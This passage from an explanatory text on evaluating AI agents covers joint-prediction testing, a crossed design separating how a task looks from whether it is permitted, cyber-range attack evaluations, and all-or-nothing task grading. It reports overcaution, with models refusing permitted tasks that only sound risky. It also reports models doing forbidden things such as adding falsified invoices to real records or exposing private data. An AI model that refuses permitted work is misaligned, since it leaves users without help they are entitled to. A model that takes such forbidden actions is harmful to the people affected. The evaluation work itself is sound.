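*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to test joint predictions. In its example, a bag holds many coins, each with its own unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. A predictor that gives heads a 50% chance on every toss is right about each toss taken alone. But it ignores that a coin that has landed heads once has a 2/3 chance of landing heads again. If a tester draws ten coins from a bag of 10,000, putting each back, the chance of drawing any coin more than once is only about 0.45%, so the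 predictor's mistake almost never matters in the test.

In dyadic sampling, the tester picks two inputs at random and fills the test with random repeats of those two, for example ten tosses divided between two coins. Repeating a single coin would not be enough, because a predictor that treated all coins as the same coin would do perfectly on that test. With two coins, it would wrongly use heads on one coin as evidence about the other.

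Osband and colleagues compared the best possible predictor with one that always answered 50%, on a simple statistical problem with two possible outcomes. When each input had five or more numbers, the uninformed predictor's error was less than twice the best one's, even in a test of 10,000 random inputs. With dyadic sampling, ten inputs were enough to reach twice the error. On real datasets, the tuned methods were about equally good at single predictions, but dyadic sampling revealed significant differences in their joint predictions.

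They describe the method as a heuristic because a predictor could do well on pairs of inputs but badly on larger groups. With invoices, the tester must also decide which cases count as related. Two invoices might share a supplier, a currency or a working session, and pairing them by supplier won't reveal failures that cluster by session.

### Separating how a task looks from whether it is allowed

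In many safety tests, the harmful requests sound harmful and the harmless ones don't, so an agent could pass them all by reacting only to alarming words. To find out whether an agent responds to the right factor, a tester has to use a crossed design, which varies how a request sounds independently of whether it is permitted.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, did this with 1,000 families of four tasks. The tasks in a family share the same tools and general workflow. One family concerns a $50,000 invoice:

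| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Add a mock invoice to a budget log in a test environment | Add an "adjusted" invoice to the company's real records before an audit |
| Looks risky | "Inject" a "fabricated" invoice into a log in an isolated test environment | Add a falsified invoice to the real records to mislead auditors |

The cells that matter most are the ones where appearance and permission point in different directions:

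| Model | Completed risky-looking permitted tasks | Acted safely on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 almost never took the forbidden action, however routine it looked, but it failed most of the permitted tasks that sounded dangerous. Such failures probably aren't mainly due to a lack of ability, at least for Qwen. The "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90% of these tasks, compared with 37% for the standard version, but the uncensored version was also much less safe on the forbidden ones.

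GPT-5.5's 28.7% is not an estimate of how often it would complete ordinary office work, because many of the risky-looking requests are worded in ways few people would use. One asks the agent to "penetrate" a school's bulletin system when the user only wants to praise a student. The grading is also uncertain. When people scored the same run for helpfulness from 0 to 3, they gave the same score only half the time, and a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure.

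Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to rewrite an agent's reasoning before each action. With this addition, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking permitted tasks and was still safe on 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden ones. However, its safety rate over all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so it must have become less safe on at least one of the other kinds. A tester who changes an agent to fix its behavior on one kind of task should therefore retest it on all four.

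### Running the whole attack

An end-to-end test includes whatever combinations the agent's own steps produce, even ones nobody listed in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model solved 73% of isolated expert-level tasks. On a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

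The isolated score would have been a poor predictor of the result. If the model had a 73% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps, it would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. To finish 30% of the time, it needs an average success rate of about 96% per step, so most steps on the range must be easier for it than the isolated expert tasks.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version of the model finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts. By then, the isolated tasks were too easy to measure further progress. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours.

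The other range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so the harder range had fewer steps. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed there after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

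Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 3 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and with 6, from 26% to 88%. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at the 32-step range, a difference at least this large would occur more than a third of the time. The later version's success on the other range is further evidence that it had improved.

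More attempts would be expensive, because each can use up to 100 million tokens. The result also depends on that limit, since AISI found that the model was still making progress as it approached it. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a test of the whole attack leaves out conditions an attacker would often face.

### Everyday tasks, graded all or nothing

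End-to-end tests of everyday work can be much cheaper. Koc and colleagues wrote ShellBench's 100 tasks by grouping over 10 million messages that people had sent to AI assistants and starting from the most common kinds. The agent gets a realistic set of files, some out of date or contradictory, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of its attempts at an estimated $0.19 per attempt, so 300 attempts would cost about $57. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at an estimated $1.10 per attempt.

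Making good tasks and grading them takes the most work. Four people besides the author reviewed each task, and a language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Across all models and harnesses, 42.9% of attempts passed. When attempts at the same task were grouped in threes, 59.9% of groups had at least one pass and 26.5% had three.

An all-or-nothing score can hide how close an agent came to passing. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that decided the choice. The files it was given included an outdated listing and a private booking. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because the agent did not name the required files. For a user who wants just a restaurant, those 518 would count as successes, raising the success rate from 26% to 87%.

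The separate criteria also reveal failures that a check of the finished work would miss. Of the attempts that met every criterion for correctness, 11.2% failed at least one safety criterion, for example by exposing private information. Some safety criteria penalize omissions, such as leaving a child's school pickup out of a schedule, so the figure doesn't measure actual harm.

Combining many criteria also combines the grader's errors. When people checked a sample of the grader's verdicts on single criteria, they agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 failures. For safety criteria, they agreed with 10 of 17 failures, so the 11.2% may be too high. If about 6% of passes are wrong and the errors are independent, an attempt graded as passing all eight of its criteria has a nearly 40% chance of having at least one wrong verdict. Koc and colleagues did not compare the grader's verdicts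 on whole tasks with people's. The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested.

### Finding the step that failed

A tester can learn more from each full run by recording how far the agent got. Suppose the invoice assistant completes 36 of 100 full runs. If only 40 runs reached the approval step and 36 of those succeeded, then 60 of the 64 failures happened before that step, and testing the approval rule more thoroughly would not help much.

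The 40 runs that reached the step may have been the easier ones, so the assistant might succeed less than 90% of the time if it got there more often. One way to find out is to help it past the earlier obstacle. *Beyond End-to-End Success* did this in matched runs of a security task, giving the agent either a hint about the obstacle or an uninformative message of the same length. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the key checkpoint in 95.4% of the runs with the hint and 65.5% of those with the uninformative message. This is much better evidence about the cause of failure than reading the records of failed runs, because the two sets differ only in the hint.

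The diagnosis did not hold for a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same hint made the agent less likely to reach the checkpoint, and reaching it no longer reliably predicted success. A developer who relied on the earlier diagnosis would have worked on the wrong part of the task.

Testers can also save the agent's state during full runs and restart from that point. If seven of ten runs complete the first 25 steps of a 32-step task, ten restarts from each saved state give 70 tests of the remaining steps without repeating the earlier ones. The saved states include the agent's own mistakes, but the 70 tests cover only seven different histories, so they can't replace more full runs.

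The tester can also use the saved states to test the transport assumption. The tester runs the same step from clean prepared states and from saved ones, using comparable invoices, and compares the success rates. If the assistant applies the approval rule correctly 95% of the time from clean states but only 80% from saved ones, something in the earlier work is making the step harder. The tester can then remove parts of the history, such as old error messages or a summary of the session, and see which removal brings the rate back up.
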